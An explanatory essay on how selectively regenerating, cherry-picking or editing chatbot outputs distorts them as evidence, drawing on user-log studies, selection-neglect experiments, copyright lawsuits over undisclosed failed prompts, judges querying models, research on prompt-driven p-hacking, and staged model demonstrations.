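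In the logs, developers were also about twice as likely to ask the tool again as their next action after rejecting an edit (24.3%) as after accepting one (11.9%). Some of the requests after an accepted edit were probably for the next task. Asking again is fine here because a programmer can usually read or run the code to see if it does the job. Nam and colleagues took identical repeats as a sign that the first edit had failed. They included only developers who had used the tool at least 24 times that month, so the figures don't describe occasional users.

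General chat logs have a similar share of exact repeats and many more reworded ones. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, which contains over a million conversations with ChatGPT. It classed 4.77% of the messages as the same request with nothing new added, or about 6.5% of those that came after a conversation's first message. Another 26.51%, more than five times as many, were new attempts in which the user refined the prompt, clarified it or gave feedback on the last answer. The exact repeats weren't quite regeneration either, because the old answer stays in the prompt when a user retypes a request in the same chat.

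These percentages are rough. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn in about a hundred conversations by hand, then tried to automate the labelling with GPT-4o-mini. With six labels to choose from, the model matched the human label only 49% of the time. The hand labels do support the general picture. More than half of the later turns contained feedback on the model's previous answer, and praise was rare. Satisfied users mostly move on without comment, and so does a user who has finally got the answer they wanted.

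None of these logs records what the user hoped to hear. Someone may repeat a prompt because they want working code, a funnier poem or reassurance that they can mix two medicines, so the 7% doesn't measure the share of people who regenerate until the answer matches a belief they already hold.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with most of what is needed to measure directly whether users regenerate answers they dislike. They gave 192 people four hard two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and then estimated again. The interface had a "Regenerate Response" button, and the researchers kept the conversations. But the paper's main results don't include how often people pressed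 the button, or whether they pressed it more after an answer that contradicted their first guess.

The reported results show participants deferring to the model. The average probability they gave to its answer rose from 53% to 81% during the conversation. But few people have a favourite answer to a question about Lojban, and people with something at stake should be more likely to regenerate until they get the answer they prefer. None of these studies measures how common this is.

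### Do people allow for selection?

Anyone who sees only the last answer could in principle correct for the missing ones. But in experiments with balls, dice and numbers, economists have usually found that people treat selected evidence as if it were a random sample, which is called *selection neglect*.

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports experiments in which people earned money for accurately estimating the average of six numbers. A computer drew the numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed the numbers on the same side of 100 as that guess, adding others only if it had fewer than three to show. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a test on it before starting.

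In one task, a participant whose first number was 150 would also see 110, 150 and 110. Those four numbers average 130. The two missing numbers must both be below 100, so they are 70 on average, and including them lowers the estimate to 110. A control group of 38 people saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each missing one, and their median estimate was 110. The median among the 74 people who had to work out the missing numbers themselves was 120.

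Enke put the estimates on a scale from 0, for someone who corrects fully, to 1, for someone who simply averages what is on the screen. Across all eight tasks, the people who saw selected numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group. That average combines two kinds of people, since 60% of participants were best described as either correcting fully or simply averaging. Feedback after six practice tasks didn't help. An on-screen reminder to think about the missing numbers cut the neglect by about half, which suggests that many people could make the correction but didn't think of it.

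*Everyday econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment with 192 people on learning from other people's choices. A project succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22. An investor saw one die and could look up the results of earlier projects with the same number on that die. In the main version of the game, the records covered only projects that other players had chosen to invest in after seeing a different die. Those projects did better than average because the other players had avoided projects with low numbers on the die they saw. People who saw only the chosen projects invested 7 to 8 percentage points more often than those who saw the results of every project. In the last five rounds, the rates were 36% and 28%. A risk-neutral investor who worked out the odds would have invested 20% of the time.

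The bias grew when the other players chose better. Barron and colleagues replaced one player in each group of three with a computer that invested only in winners, and the remaining players then invested even more. Similarly, readers may well overrate a chatbot more when the person selecting its answers is better at picking out convincing ones.

A simpler online version with 1,000 people included two extra tasks that told participants the odds. One task gave the odds a perfect reasoner would calculate, and the other gave the odds someone would calculate by taking the records at face value. Barron and colleagues could then check which set of odds each person's original choices matched. On a scale where 1 is a perfect reasoner and 0 is fully naive, the average in the main condition was −0.09, although participants had a full description of how the game worked.

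In one experiment, selection neglect disappeared only among people who knew the exact selection rule. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, gave each participant a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red with equal probability. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls and showed every red one but only a tenth of the blue ones, so even an urn with 10 red balls would produce a display about half red. Participants then guessed how many red balls the urn held. The three groups of 62 people differed only in what they knew about the selection.

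| What participants knew | How often they guessed 60 red balls |
|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% |
| That some draws were missing, but not which | 53.1% |
| Nothing about missing draws | 56.6% |

The right frequency was about a third, so people who knew the exact rule did well. Knowing only that some draws were missing hardly helped. People who knew only this were just as confident as those who knew the rule, and their confidence rose from round to round, although many saw far more red than would be plausible in a random sample from any of the three urns.

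Enke's participants and Barron and colleagues' investors also knew the rules, and most still got it wrong, so knowing the rules can't be enough. The difficulty of the problem probably explains the difference. López-Pérez and colleagues asked people to choose among three urns, whereas Enke's participants had to average six numbers, usually for two problems at once. When Enke made the numbers simpler or fewer, neglect fell.

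People who read a chatbot answer on social media are most like the group that knew some draws were missing. They know that regenerate buttons exist, but not how the person who posted the answer used one. These results suggest that many of them will treat the answer as if it were a single draw.

The experiments apply less clearly to the man with the medicines, because he saw the "no" answers and doesn't have to infer that they exist. He only has to count them, but he has already decided that they were mistakes.

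### When asking again is sound

Asking again does no harm when the user can recognise a right answer without relying on the model. Someone who has forgotten the title of a film will often know it on sight. Their memory is then the evidence that the title is right, so it doesn't matter whether the model names it on the first try or the ninth. A user can likewise check a piece of code by running it.

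However, recognizing an answer as right is no test if it sounds right because the user already believed it. Even deliberate checking can fail. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers GPT-4's answers to 48 difficult questions and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. The research made them more confident in the model's answer, including when it was wrong. This happened even in a group that earned an extra $15 for every correct answer.

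People who want variety can also regenerate as often as they like. Someone choosing a name for a cat or an opening line for a speech isn't using the model's answer as evidence, so there is no likelihood ratio for regeneration to weaken.

A user who does want evidence can ask many times if they count every answer. They don't need to fix the number in advance, since a complete record means the same thing whatever made them stop. Asking again may then show that the model isn't sure, which a single answer doesn't show. Recchia and colleagues looked at 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the model had got the question wrong when the researchers asked it beforehand. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer this time, because of the participant's wording, the random draw or both. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the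 answer together by probing it in different ways, or did both. They benefited because they took a contradiction as a reason to doubt the model, whereas a user who is waiting for a "yes" stops asking once the model changes its answer to "yes".

Regenerating is also harmless when the reason has nothing to do with the conclusion, such as when a reply breaks off halfway or comes in the wrong language. "It was badly argued" is a more doubtful reason, because people tend to look harder for flaws in arguments they dislike. Users can check their motives by asking whether they would have regenerated an equally bad argument for the answer they wanted.

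## Chosen answers as evidence in court and in research

Litigants who file only the chatbot answers that most help their case are selecting much as the man with the medicines did, but they do it on purpose, and their opponents want to see the other answers. Since 2024, American judges have been deciding when opponents may see them. Researchers who use models to label their data rarely face such an opponent, and they have many more answers to choose from.

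### The missing summaries in Tremblay v. OpenAI

The novelist Paul Tremblay and several other authors sued OpenAI in California in 2023 for training ChatGPT on their books. They attached an exhibit in which ChatGPT summarised the books when prompted, and argued that such accurate summaries showed the model had retained knowledge of the text. OpenAI asked for the account settings and for the prompts and outputs that the authors had left out of the exhibit.

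The missing results matter a lot here because a model could write a decent summary from reviews alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model produces an accurate summary 60% of the time if it was trained on the book and 20% of the time if it was trained only on reviews. One unselected summary then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the lawyers were prepared to try five times and file the best result, the ratio is about 1.5.

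The authors refused, citing work-product protection, which lets a party keep materials prepared for a lawsuit from the other side. Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered them to hand over everything in June 2024. Maatman, Donoho and Spurlock set out his reasons in *California Federal Court Rejects AI Class Action Plaintiffs’ Cherry-Picking*. He considered the test results "more in the nature of bare facts" than lawyers' work. He also reasoned that even if the protection applied, the authors had given it up by putting a large share of those facts in their complaint. The unfavourable results were relevant to OpenAI's defence, and OpenAI couldn't recreate them without knowing the settings and the exact wording of the prompts.

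In August, District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed the order. eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* quotes her explanation that lawyers had written the prompts, which therefore contained their "mental impressions and opinions about how to interrogate ChatGPT". A party that reveals some factual work product may have to reveal the rest on the same subject, but a lawyer's opinions stay protected unless they are themselves at issue and the other side has a compelling need for them. OpenAI had not shown that either condition was met.

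Illman had found that the unfavourable results would probably help OpenAI understand the favourable ones. Martínez-Olguín reversed on the ground that this wasn't enough to override the protection. The authors still had to disclose the prompts and outputs behind the results in their complaint, according to Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026). But the authors had chosen those answers, which don't reveal how many others there were.

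### The music publishers' denominator

A later case in the same court has examined that question in much more detail. Concord Music Group and other publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 over song lyrics that its model Claude had reproduced. The publishers gave Anthropic nearly 5,000 prompt-output pairs that they relied on, and Anthropic asked for the rest. The publishers claimed that lyrics were easy to obtain, and Anthropic argued that this claim would fail "if those successes required hundreds of unsuccessful attempts".

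Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen at first refused Anthropic's request for the publishers' failed prompts. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (May 2025), she agreed with the Tremblay reversal that such prompts were protected. The publishers had so far cited their outputs only as examples of infringement, and it wasn't yet clear how they would try to prove that infringement was easy or widespread. She left Anthropic free to ask again.

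By October the publishers had said they planned to argue that Claude's guardrails, the measures meant to stop it reproducing lyrics, were ineffective because investigators had still got lyrics from it. Van Keulen ruled that Anthropic could respond by showing how often the guardrails had worked. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court’s October 12, 2025 Order* (2025) lists the three numbers she ordered the publishers to disclose about their own prompts within a large sample of Claude conversations: how many there were, how many produced lyrics, and how many met a guardrail or otherwise failed.

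Counts of successes and failures reveal much less of a lawyer's thinking than the prompts do, and sometimes they are all a reader needs. If an investigator sends the same prompt repeatedly and the draws are independent, the probability of a record with *s* successes and *f* failures is proportional to $p^s(1-p)^f$, where *p* is the answer rate. The order of the results and the text of the failures therefore add nothing to an estimate of *p*. But if the investigator rewords the prompt after each failure, each wording has its own answer rate, and the totals can't show whether the successes came from ordinary requests or from one very strange one.

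Van Keulen's order of 18 December 2025 divided the evidence along similar lines. The publishers planned to have investigators testify that they had got past the guardrails with prompts that "anyone could do". eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic’s Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026) reports that she therefore thought the successful prompts had to be compared with the unsuccessful ones, to see whether the investigators had used tricks that ordinary users wouldn't. She ordered the publishers to produce every prompt and output that investigators and client witnesses had submitted after the lawsuit began. The passage quoted in *Split decision* (2025), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, shows that this included prompts that lawyers had drafted and passed on to investigators.

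For the investigation before the lawsuit, however, she allowed Anthropic only statistics. The publishers wanted to use that investigation mainly to show that lyrics were easy to get and that Anthropic had infringed wilfully, and she thought that for this purpose the text of the failed prompts mattered less than the fact that any query had worked. But if the publishers were "supplying the numerator", she wrote, Anthropic was "entitled to discover the denominator". She also required separate counts for disputed results, because the two sides disagreed about what counted as a success when Claude had apparently made up the lyrics.

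Even a complete record of the investigators' attempts wouldn't show how often ordinary users get lyrics, because the investigators were trying to get them. That frequency can be estimated from a random sample of real conversations. In May, van Keulen had ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of 5 million prompt-output pairs, half from the weeks before the lawsuit and half from the five months after. If a share *p* of all records is relevant, a random sample of *n* records estimates that share with a relative margin of error of about $1.96/\sqrt{np}$ at 95% confidence. The court used an expected share of 0.00006, so 5 million records should include about 300 relevant ones, which gives a margin of 11.3%. The publishers had asked for a 5% margin, which would have taken about 26 million records, and Anthropic had offered 25%, which would have taken about one million.

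This sample could also include the investigators' own conversations. Anthropic held the conversations but couldn't tell which accounts belonged to the publishers' agents, and a few hundred of the agents' prompts would be enough to distort an estimate based on about 300 records. That was one reason Anthropic needed the publishers' counts.

The parties then argued over a second set of about 15,000 records, which Anthropic had found by searching for song titles and lyrics. The publishers objected that a set collected by keyword wasn't representative and that rates calculated from it could mislead. They were right that it couldn't be used to estimate how often Claude produces lyrics in general. Anthropic replied that the publishers could explain this at trial, and that it still needed to know which records came from the publishers. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees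 with Anthropic* (2025) reports that the judge extended the three counts to this set but barred Anthropic from asking witnesses about the numbers in depositions.

Anthropic used the distinction between investigators and users when it asked the court in April 2026 to decide the case without a trial. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), it argued that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs at issue, and that whoever enters a prompt, rather than Anthropic, is the direct infringer. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a hearing on 30 October 2026, the district judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of outputs in dispute.

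### "Tens of thousands of attempts"

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and attached, as Exhibit J, 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from its articles. In February 2024 OpenAI replied that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products, though it didn't accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law. In the motion, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024), OpenAI said that it took "tens of thousands of attempts" to get these "highly anomalous results", and that the Times got them only by using deceptive prompts to exploit a bug.

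The Times's side said that OpenAI "bizarrely mischaracterizes as 'hacking'" what was simply the use of its products, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024) reports that the newspaper argued in a March filing that the first few words or sentences of an article had been enough to make GPT-4 produce articles it had memorised. This answers the charge of trickery but doesn't show how many attempts were made, which matters because even a simple prompt can have a low success rate.

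For the question of whether GPT-4 *can* reproduce the articles, the number of attempts hardly matters. A model that had never learned a passage would have to guess it token by token. Suppose, generously, that it had an even chance of guessing each token correctly. It would get 100 tokens in a row with a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰, and fifty thousand attempts would raise that only to about 1 in 10²⁵. In the terms used earlier, $p_0$ is so close to zero that selection doesn't weaken the evidence. Summaries like those in the Tremblay exhibit are far more vulnerable, since a model can produce one without having read the book. (The continuation has to be text that the prompt didn't supply, and it doesn't show whether the model learned the passage from the newspaper's site or from a copy elsewhere.)

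Estimating how often GPT-4 copies requires knowing the number of attempts. If the Times filed every success, its 100 examples would mean a success rate of one in 200 if they took 20,000 attempts, but one in two if they took 200. The rate matters to claims that readers use ChatGPT as a substitute for the newspaper, because a reader won't make hundreds of attempts to get one article. But even a low rate can produce many copies when hundreds of millions of people use a product.

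OpenAI has had trouble obtaining the newspaper's unsuccessful prompts. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025), the New York court denied a motion to compel on facts similar to those in Tremblay, but without prejudice, so OpenAI could ask again. The news organisations wanted to see what happened in ordinary use and won an order for 20 million ChatGPT logs. In a December objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that the disclosure was disproportionately large and that the court had given too little weight to users' privacy.

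### An expert who couldn't recall his prompts

In Matter of Weber, a 2024 case in a New York surrogate's court, an expert witness estimated how much a trust had lost because a trustee kept a Bahamas property too long. He had used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to cross-check his calculations. On the stand, he couldn't recall what he had asked it or say what sources it had relied on.

Judge Jonathan Schopf himself asked Copilot, on three of the court's computers, for the value of $250,000 invested in a particular Vanguard fund from the end of 2004 to the end of January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. He wrote that the fact that the answers varied at all called into question Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence.

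The three figures differ by only about 0.3%, which would rarely change a damages award. They could also all be wrong by a similar amount, since repeated runs show only how consistent an answer is. The missing prompt was a bigger problem. Without it, nobody could estimate how often Copilot would have given the expert's figure, or find out whether he had kept asking until Copilot agreed with him. There is no evidence that he did. Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, so that the court can hold a hearing on whether to admit it. Proposed evidence rules would impose related checks more widely.

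### Judges who ask models what words mean

Courts often give a word in a contract or statute its ordinary meaning, and some judges have used language models to help find it. In Snell v. United Specialty Insurance, a 2024 case in a federal appeals court, one issue was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The court decided the case on other grounds, but Judge Kevin Newsom wrote in a separate opinion that he had asked ChatGPT and Google's chatbot, then called Bard, and got a yes from both. He suggested that models might be useful alongside dictionaries because they are trained on enormous amounts of everyday writing.

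He took more care a few months later in United States v. Deleon, where the question was whether a robber who points a gun at a cashier has "physically restrained" them. He asked three models the same question about the phrase's ordinary meaning, ten times each, and described all thirty responses as variations on a common core. This addresses the worry that he had stopped at an answer he liked. He could still have missed a minority answer, since a model that gives a different answer a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of never doing so in ten draws.

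Repeating one question also can't show how the model would have answered a different one. A judge could ask what "physically restrained" means, whether a person held at gunpoint is physically restrained, or whether physical restraint requires touching someone. Each is a fair way to put the matter, and a judge with a view of the case may unknowingly choose the wording that favours that view.

Tests suggest that models' answers to legal questions depend heavily on wording. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), the law professor Jonathan Choi found that models' judgements about legal language were highly sensitive to how the prompt was phrased, which model was used and how its output was turned into an answer. In *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), Purushothama, Min and colleagues found that changing the format of questions about how legal texts apply to facts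 could lead the same model to very different conclusions. Its answers also correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. So if both sides in a dispute query models, each may well find an answer in its favour to file.

A judge or litigant could avoid much of this by settling the prompt's wording on cases whose answers are already known. In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams (2024) asked GPT-3.5 whether various objects are "vehicles", running each prompt 100 times to get a distribution of replies. They compared the results with a survey of more than 2,800 people and kept the prompt that matched it best. This is also selection, but the criterion was agreement with ordinary speakers, which doesn't depend on who would win a later case.

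### Choosing the analysis after seeing the result

Researchers who use models as instruments make many such choices before they get a result. Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. A model can now label the sentences in minutes, where student assistants used to do it by hand. The researcher chooses the model, the prompt, the temperature and the rule for converting the output into labels. Each combination of these choices is called a *configuration*.

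By convention, a comparison is statistically significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05. When there is no real difference and the test's assumptions hold, 5% of comparisons will still pass. In that case, a researcher who tries five configurations and reports the best one has a 23% chance of a false finding if the results are independent, and a 64% chance with twenty configurations. These figures come from the formula for getting at least one "yes" in *n* tries, with $p_0$ at 5%. Companies that privately test several variants of a model and publish only the best score benefit from the same selection effect.

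Results from different configurations aren't independent, because they come from the same texts. Models also make systematic errors. If a model tends to classify any sentence about taxes as right-wing, it will find a difference between two parties that differ only in how often they mention taxes.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how far such choices can change a study's conclusion. They gathered 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as detecting political ideology, hate speech or humour, that already had human labels. They relabelled the texts with 18 models, from systems with a billion parameters up to GPT-4o, using five to seven reasonable prompts per task, and produced 13 million labels. For each of 2,361 hypotheses a researcher might plausibly test, they compared the conclusion from the human labels with that from every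 configuration.

| What a researcher might want | Share of hypotheses for which some configuration delivers it |
|---|---|
| A significant difference where the human labels show none | 94.4% |
| No significant difference where the human labels show one | 98.1% |
| A significant difference in the opposite direction | 68.3% |

These figures assume a free choice among about a hundred configurations, including very small models that a sceptical reviewer might question. Even if each test had a false positive rate of exactly 5%, a hundred independent tests would produce at least one false positive more than 99% of the time, so the first row is less surprising than it looks. The third row is harder to explain by chance, because random error would have to cancel out a real difference and then produce a significant one in the opposite direction.

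Honest researchers who use only one configuration also get wrong answers. Baumann and colleagues estimated the average risk of a wrong answer at 31% for the best models in the study and 50% for the smallest. The measure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so a program that always reported "no difference" would also score 50%. The risk ranged from about 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some configurations on political ideology. Models missed real differences more often than they reported false ones.

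Prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors, compared with 21% for task characteristics, so careful prompting did little to make a conclusion safer on average. This finding is compatible with the table because different prompts still mislabel different texts, so a researcher looking for a particular result can choose among prompts.

The best predictor of a wrong conclusion was a *p*-value near 0.05, where error rates approached 70%. This is partly because the study treats a conclusion as correct if it falls on the same side of 0.05 as the result from human labels. If that result is 0.049, a second team of human labellers might also reverse it. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that results from human labels are themselves estimates. The study tested models from the GPT-4o generation and found that stronger models had a lower risk of wrong conclusions, so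 current models would probably do better.

Human labels gave the best protection against false positives. With just 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correcting for the model's errors. Statistical corrections brought the rate down to its proper level, but they increased the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

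A reader of the published paper can't easily detect this selection. If the researcher reports the winning prompt, model and settings, someone who runs them again will usually get similar labels and the same significant result. All the variation was among configurations that the paper doesn't mention, so Baumann and colleagues want researchers to disclose every combination they tried. Several reporting checklists include the same recommendation.

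### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Scientists usually guard against this kind of selection by preregistering their studies, which means publishing the hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting any data. This works because nobody can try out analyses on data that don't exist yet. But when a model produces the data, a researcher can run every configuration, choose the best, preregister it, and then present the same results as if they had been collected afterwards. The registration would be accurate except for implying that the researcher hadn't already seen the results.

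Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose using a model that nobody can have tried. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers the prompts, settings, statistical tests, rules for handling unusable outputs, and a precise description of which future models qualify. Only the analysis run on the first qualifying model released after registration counts. A prompt that happens to push one model towards a desired answer will often fail to do so with the next.

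They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. For the first, models judged whether a human or AI wrote each of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020. All the reviews predate widely available chatbots, so every "AI" label is presumably false, and a configuration counted as a successful hack if it labeled at least 3% of them "AI". For the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day had fewer about half the time, but a researcher claiming that a diet introduced between the two days had worked would want a higher figure, so a configuration counted as a successful hack if it chose the later day in at least 53% of pairs.

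Thomas and colleagues ran 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. For each hack, they checked whether the same configuration also worked on the next model released. It failed in 17 of 23 cases with the reviews and 32 of 44 with the diaries, or about 73% in both. They also preregistered the experiment, as they recommend, on 25 March 2026. xAI released Grok 4.20 six days later. Seven configurations had worked on the preceding model, GPT-5.4, but only one of them worked on Grok 4.20.

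Across all the diary results with usable answers, 24% crossed the 53% bar. Among configurations that had crossed it on one model, 27% did so on the next. Success on one model therefore barely predicted success on the next, and the protocol's protection depends on this. On 15 of the 18 models with usable diary results, at least one of the 11 configurations crossed the bar, so a researcher free to choose among them would usually have found something to report. Under the protocol, that researcher gets one try, with roughly a one-in-four chance of crossing the bar.

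Hacks carried over from one model to the next more often with the reviews. Of all results, 12% crossed the 3% bar, but 26% did when the hack had succeeded on the previous model. When a prompt contained ten reviews, three models in a row (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) wrongly labelled at least 3% of them as AI-written. The protocol can't filter out an error that successive models share, just as asking a model again can't correct an answer it always gets wrong.

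Most of these hacks were small. Thomas and colleagues calculate that the diary figure would have to reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two of the 44 hacks did, both on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They chose a lower threshold so that a test on 100 items could detect small shifts. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about a researcher who tunes a prompt for weeks to get a large effect. When the researchers simulated someone who registers the configuration with the best record so far, or the one with the highest current score, the next model still blocked the hack at least 60% of the time.

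A safeguard that rejected every finding would also block the false ones. To check that real findings could still pass, they resampled the diaries so that the later day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. The next model confirmed these real effects about as often as a second measurement with the original model did.

The main drawback is the wait for the next eligible model, which would have averaged 14.5 days (median 10.3) for a researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026. The researcher also can't choose the model, and the next one may be worse at the task or fail to follow the required format. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, gave no usable results for the diaries under any configuration. The researcher therefore has to set limits on price, quality and invalid outputs in the registration, in enough detail for an outsider to decide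 whether a new release qualifies.

The protocol also doesn't stop anyone from registering several times. If a researcher filed five versions of the diary study with different prompts, each with an independent 27% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 80% of the time. A reader who saw only a successful registration would again need to know how many others there were.

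## Demonstrations and published examples

A company demonstrating a new model picks the tasks, tries each one some number of times, keeps the best output and often edits it. This is much like a researcher choosing among configurations, and nobody expects the company to register its choice beforehand.

Suppose a model succeeds at a certain kind of hard task 5% of the time. A company picks 40 such tasks and tries each one five times. Each task has a 23% chance of at least one success, so the company can expect to succeed at least once on about nine tasks. If it shows one success from each of those, viewers see nine successes and no failures, even though only about ten of the 200 attempts succeeded.

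### What each choice hides

The company hides how narrow the model's ability is when it chooses the tasks, since a model that can do only nine things can fill the same video as one that can do nine hundred. It hides the success rate when it chooses the best output for each task. If it also doesn't disclose the failures, viewers can't correct for either choice. They also don't learn what the failures look like, which matters to anyone who plans to use the model, because users lose a minute to an obvious failure but may not notice a convincing wrong answer.

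Editing can mislead viewers more than selection does, because the model did produce the selected output, while an edited demonstration may show something the model didn't do in any run. Cutting pauses makes the model look faster. Cutting a hint from the prompt makes the problem look harder than it was, and joining parts of several outputs creates an answer the model never gave.

### "Can" and "does"

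A single success proves that a model can do a task if luck can't explain the success and nobody supplied the hard part, as with the articles that GPT-4 reproduced. Readers also need the number of attempts to know how often the model succeeds.

With one success in *n* tries, the natural estimate of the success rate is $1/n$. One success in ten gives an estimate of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. The estimate also tends to be too high if the person stops at the first success. When the true rate is 10%, the estimates from people who do this average about 26%, because those who succeed on the first or second try report 100% or 50%.

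A run of failures also leaves a lot open. The highest success rate $p$ that is still compatible with *n* independent failures at 95% confidence is the one that gives such a run a probability of 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A hundred failures in a row are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%. The shortcut is too rough for small *n*. After ten failures the upper bound is 26%, not 30%, and after three it is 63%. The same bound applies to the failure rate when no failures have been seen, so a model that works 20 times in a row in a demonstration could still fail 14% of the time.

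### GPT-2's numbered samples

When OpenAI introduced GPT-2 in February 2019, it printed the number of tries next to each sample of the model's writing. The most famous sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, took 10 tries. Of the eight samples, three came on the first try, one came on the second, and the others took 5, 10, 25 and 25.

That makes 70 tries for eight good samples, a success rate of 11%. This figure depends heavily on the two prompts that needed 25 tries. Averaging the eight values of $1/n$ gives 48%, which is probably too high for the reason above. The rate also depended on the subject. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) put it at about 50% for topics that were common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and warned that the model could do poorly on technical ones.

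It isn't entirely clear what the labels count. "10 tries" could mean that the first nine were bad, but OpenAI said elsewhere that it picked the unicorn story from ten samples, so some of the other nine may have been nearly as good.

The labels also don't cover the choice of prompts. In a footnote, OpenAI admitted to "some meta-cherry-picking" because it had hand-picked the samples it displayed, though it believed they were "not too unrepresentative". A "first try" label is weaker evidence than it looks if prompts that went badly could be dropped. At a 10% success rate, someone who tries 20 prompts once each has an 88% chance of at least one first-try success.

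Many researchers who build image generators partly address this problem by printing a grid labelled "uncurated" next to their handpicked pictures. The grid usually shows a few dozen images that the model made from random inputs, with none removed. A reader can count the deformed hands and estimate how often they occur. Even if a grid of 64 images has no visible defects, the defect rate could be nearly 5%. The researchers also choose the settings, and some settings produce cleaner but less varied images.

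OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2. It printed the model's continuations of randomly chosen web pages and described these continuations as not cherry-picked. They read much worse than the unicorn story. In one, an army captain "was born in Virginia in 1829 during the Revolution".

### The Guardian's spliced essay

In September 2020 The Guardian published an opinion piece generated by GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" Tobitt (2020), in *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece*, reports that a student, Liam Porr, generated eight essays for the newspaper and that the editor, Amana Fontanella-Khan, combined the "most thought-provoking" parts. A note under the article disclosed this. But the newspaper did not publish the eight original essays or its edits, according to The Next Web's *The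 Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020).

Splicing together the best paragraphs from eight essays is a far stronger form of selection than choosing the best of the eight. Suppose each essay has ten paragraphs, and each paragraph has an independent 30% chance of being good. The chance that a given essay is good throughout is about 1 in 170,000, and the chance that at least one of the eight is good throughout is about 1 in 21,000. An editor who can take each paragraph from any of the eight essays needs only one good version of each, and has a 55% chance of getting a complete set. Real paragraphs are neither independent nor interchangeable, so the true gap is smaller, but it must still be large.

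Fontanella-Khan argued in defence that newspapers also take a human writer's draft and publish its best arguments. She told Tobitt that she wanted to capture the range of GPT-3's styles, and that the piece was representative of what its "best outputs" could be. The comparison is only partly right. An editor cutting a columnist's work has one draft, and people don't usually read a column to find out whether its author can write, as many did with GPT-3's. The published piece was good evidence that the model could write a decent paragraph, but very weak evidence that it could keep an argument going for a whole essay, which was the more doubtful ability in 2020. Charlie Beckett, who runs a journalism and AI project at the London School of Economics, said he would have liked to see the raw material.

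### Google's Gemini video

A Google video from December 2023 appeared to show its Gemini model talking with someone in real time about what they were doing on camera. In the description, Google disclosed only that it had sped up the responses. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that Gemini had received still images and typed prompts, not live video or speech. A Google spokesperson replied that the video showed "real prompts and outputs from Gemini".

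This was largely true of the outputs, but the video misled people by leaving out part of the input. In the video, Gemini seems to look at a map and invent a game in which the player guesses a country from clues. The actual prompt had described the game and its rules, and included an example round with a right and a wrong guess. Gemini did come up with a clue of its own (kangaroos and koalas, for Australia), but many models that couldn't invent the game could have done that too. The hidden prompt raises the probability of the output for a weak model and hardly changes it for a strong one. This brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1, so the output is weaker evidence that the model is strong.

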